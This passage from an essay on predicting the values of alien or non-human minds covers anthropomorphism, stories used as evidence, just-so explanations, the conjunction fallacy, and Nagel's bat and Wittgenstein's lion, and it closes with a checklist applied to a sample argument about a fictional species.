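Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that the aliens in science fiction are mostly "humans in funny suits". They may have blue skin or pointed ears, but they take revenge and fall in love for human reasons. On the covers of old pulp magazines, an insect-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, with no explanation of why a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

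This kind of projection comes from imagining ourselves in someone else's place, which usually works with other people. Someone who imagines being a sand-layer alone on her beach will feel lonely, but the sand-layer may not, because her ancestors gained nothing from company outside the mating season.

Forecasters often project human traits onto other minds through a single word, such as "jealousy", which in a human includes watching a rival, fearing a loss and feeling humiliated. A forecaster can replace the word with a behaviour, such as "drives other females away from her nest", and then ask what selection pressure would produce it. This will probably remove the humiliation from the prediction. Some human motives will remain, such as avoiding injury, which nearly any animal has reasons to do.

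People who have learned to distrust human motives can make the opposite mistake and invent a mind that is strange for effect. The strangeness holds the reader's attention and can look like proof that the writer has escaped human assumptions. Darwin's bees are famous because they think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A sacred duty to tidy the comb would have drawn little attention, although workers spend far more of their time on that.

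An example meant only to show what is possible, such as the mind that wants titanium cubes, can also become so familiar that it seems typical. A strange trait needs a cause as much as a human one does. If nothing in the stated conditions would make a species worship its own shed skin, assuming that it does is no better supported than assuming that it loves its grandchildren. It also helps to ask what the creature does on an ordinary day, including routine activities such as eating.

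### What a story can add

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters have far more children than they can raise and eat most of them, although the children can think and suffer. The Babyeaters consider this the heart of morality. The Superhappies have abolished their own pain and are horrified that humans let children feel any. They propose a compromise in which all three species would change.

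The story is a useful source of hypotheses. It suggests how a duty to eat one's young could arise. Parents who secretly spared their own children would benefit at everyone else's expense, so the others would have reason to punish them. Punishment also weakens the objection about the fox who breeds freely, and Yudkowsky noted in 2007 that enforcement changes the argument about restraint entirely. The Superhappies are a species whose kindness humans would fight to prevent, a possibility that a forecaster who had sorted aliens into kind and unkind might never have thought of.

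But the story provides no evidence that such species exist or would behave this way. Yudkowsky decided what the Babyeaters would do, and could have had them give up the practice after one conversation with the humans. Wade had no such control over his beetles, and he called one of his results "unexpected". Writers also choose minds that suit their plots. Aliens in a novella about a moral dispute have to be willing to argue about morality, so a writer is unlikely to choose a species that would ignore the starship.

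The Babyeaters also look a lot like the flour beetles as Yudkowsky had described them less than two years earlier. A reader who remembers both might feel that two separate examples support the same conclusion, but only the beetles are a real example, and they support it less strongly than Yudkowsky's account suggested.

Treating a story as evidence is easy to spot when someone writes "as the Babyeaters show", but harder when they have forgotten where an idea came from. The best way to use a story is to identify a mechanism in it and look for that mechanism in real animals. Burying beetles overproduce young and kill the surplus, so that part of the Babyeaters' life is realistic, but the beetles provide no evidence that a species would come to see the killing as a duty.

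### Explanations that fit anything

In one of Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), the elephant gets its trunk when a crocodile pulls its nose. Biologists call an evolutionary explanation a just-so story if its only support is that it fits the facts it was made up to explain. In *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, Tooby (2023) criticises the anthropologist Marvin Harris for proposing that warfare and male supremacy spread as a form of population control.

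Goodnight explains in *Multilevel selection* (2005) that a trait could have evolved in many ways, and nothing guarantees that it evolved in the most plausible one. He quotes the biologist George Williams's rule that we should assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly shows that it isn't enough. This rule excludes some explanations, but a simple explanation can still be false.

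Clutch size shows how two explanations can fit the same fact. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that elephants and lions have few young at a time, and concluded that something must be restraining them. Suppose a bird could lay eight small eggs, each with a 25% chance of producing a survivor, or four large ones, each with a 60% chance. Eight would give her 2 survivors on average, and four would give her 2.4. She might lay four to spare the food supply, or because four gives her the most surviving young. A biologist could test this by adding a few eggs to her nest. If she then raised more young than before, she had been laying fewer than she could raise. If she raised fewer, four was probably her own best number.

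Just-so stories about alien values are harder to catch than those about real birds, because nobody can test them by adding eggs to a nest. The simplest check is to tell the opposite story. For example, we could argue that band-dwellers would mourn their dead because they live so closely together, or that they wouldn't because a band of twenty can't do without half its hunters while they grieve. If both stories sound about equally good, neither is much evidence about whether band-dwellers mourn. It is also harder to fit a story to the facts if the prediction comes first, as it did with the naked mole-rat.

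Adding detail to a story, such as the five-step story about octopuses, makes it less likely to be true, but people often find the detailed version more convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because everyone it describes is also a bank teller.

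Experts made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was about 0.14%. Another group gave an average of about 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

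Forecasts about aliens are especially open to this error because nearly all of the detail is invented. "They evolved beside a predator that imitated their young, and they distrust strangers" sounds more convincing than "They distrust strangers". Knowing about such a predator would make it reasonable to expect distrust, but a guess about one doesn't justify the same confidence. It helps to estimate how likely the bare claim is before anyone explains it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that far fewer participants made the error when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. A forecaster could ask how many of a hundred alien species would distrust strangers, and how many of those would have had such a predator.

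### Improving other minds until they agree

Predictions of idealised values are especially easy to bias. Oesterheld warns against idealising distant agents towards our own views. Nobody can watch an alien reflect, so the forecaster has to imagine its reflection, and may stop as soon as the alien reaches a conclusion the forecaster finds sensible. Sidgwick may have done this when he imagined a bee who looks for a milder solution than killing her brothers.

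A vegetarian might predict that after a thousand years of careful thought, the Babyeaters would stop eating children because the children suffer. A libertarian might predict that they would let each family choose. The Babyeaters already know that their children suffer, so the vegetarian has to explain what new fact or argument would change their minds.

One warning sign is that the imagined alien changes its mind wherever it disagreed with the author and nowhere else. If reflection were equally likely to settle each of ten disagreements for either side, the author would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. The odds would be better if there were moral truths and the author was right about them, but hardly anyone is right about everything, so some of the author's own views should change as well.

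A forecaster can reduce the bias by deciding which facts the aliens will learn, and which arguments they will hear and in what order, before working out what the aliens would conclude. The forecaster can then reverse the roles and have an imagined Babyeater idealise humans by the same procedure. The Babyeater might conclude that humans, once they had overcome their squeamishness, would see the point of eating babies. Anyone who rejects that prediction needs a reason, and should reject the vegetarian's prediction too if it has the same fault.

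### Bats and lions

Some philosophers think that we can't imagine certain minds at all, however careful we are. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel considers the bat, which finds its way by calling and listening for echoes. We can imagine flying about at dusk, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down all day. Nagel argues that this tells us only what it would be like for us to behave like bats, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

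Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Philosophers disagree about what he meant. On a common reading, words get their meaning from the way of life of those who use them, and a lion's life is so unlike ours that we couldn't understand it even with a dictionary of its language.

A forecaster can reply that we don't need to share an animal's experience to predict what it will choose. Food sharing among vampire bats is an example. A vampire bat can starve after a few nights without a meal, and its roost-mates sometimes bring up blood to feed it. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported in 2013 that the amount of blood a bat had received from another was a better predictor than kinship of how much it would give back. They found this without needing to know how echolocation feels. Nagel leaves room for such findings,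 because he accepts that bats feel some form of pain, fear, hunger and lust.

The reply works for blood sharing because researchers could watch many real choices. It works less well when a choice is unlike any on record. Suppose engineers could build a device that replaced a bat's echoes with a picture that was just as accurate and less tiring to use. Whether a bat would want this might depend on what echoes are like for it, and we couldn't work that out from its history of sharing blood. Researchers could let some bats try the device and then choose. Nobody can do that with a species that is still imaginary, so a forecaster would have to reason from whatever shaped the species' preferences.

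The lion raises a different problem. To predict a preference, we first have to describe the options, and our descriptions may not match the animal's. Suppose a lion lets one cub eat from his kill and drives another away. We might say that he favours his own offspring, but he might be responding to a familiar smell, or to the cub's slow approach. These descriptions lead to different predictions about an unrelated cub with a familiar smell. Researchers could test each description separately without understanding how lions communicate. If the lion could talk, even badly, they could also ask him about cubs he hadn't met, so Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a talking lion seems too pessimistic about prediction.

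We can know what an animal would choose without knowing how much it would enjoy the result. We may need to know both to judge whether a future run by another species would be good, and Nagel's doubt that we can imagine what another animal experiences still applies to its enjoyment.

### A checklist for one bad argument

The following argument about the sand-layer contains most of these errors.

> Sand-layers lay two hundred eggs at a time, so their beaches must often have run short of food. Beaches where mothers laid fewer eggs would have survived best. Civilised sand-layers would therefore honour restraint, and their elders would teach it to the young in cool white temples by the sea. After long reflection they would extend it to all living things and leave Earth in peace.

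| Question to ask | Answer for this argument |
|---|---|
| Which stated condition produces each trait? | Nothing produces elders who teach. Adults avoid each other and the young scatter when they hatch. |
| What else would have the same result? | Eating other mothers' eggs would also thin out a beach. |
| Could a cheat do better? | Yes. A mother who laid all two hundred among restrained neighbours would leave more young. |
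| Does any word bring in a human motive? | "Honour" assumes that sand-layers care what others think of them. |
| Is the opposite story as good? | Yes. Hungry beaches could just as well have favoured grabbing food first. |
| How likely is the bare claim? | Less likely than it sounds. The temples make it vivid but give no reason to believe it. |
| Does reflection lead to the author's own views? | Apparently. The argument gives no reason why restraint about eggs would become respect for wildlife. |
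| Does any evidence come from real animals? | None. |

Replacing the temples with a yearly feast of stolen eggs would be no improvement. Egg-eating is a reasonable hypothesis, but a yearly feast requires companions and a calendar, and a solitary hunter has little use for either. The conditions do support the much more mundane prediction that an animal that lays her eggs in sand would choose the spot carefully, but they aren't enough to predict what she would do about Earth.
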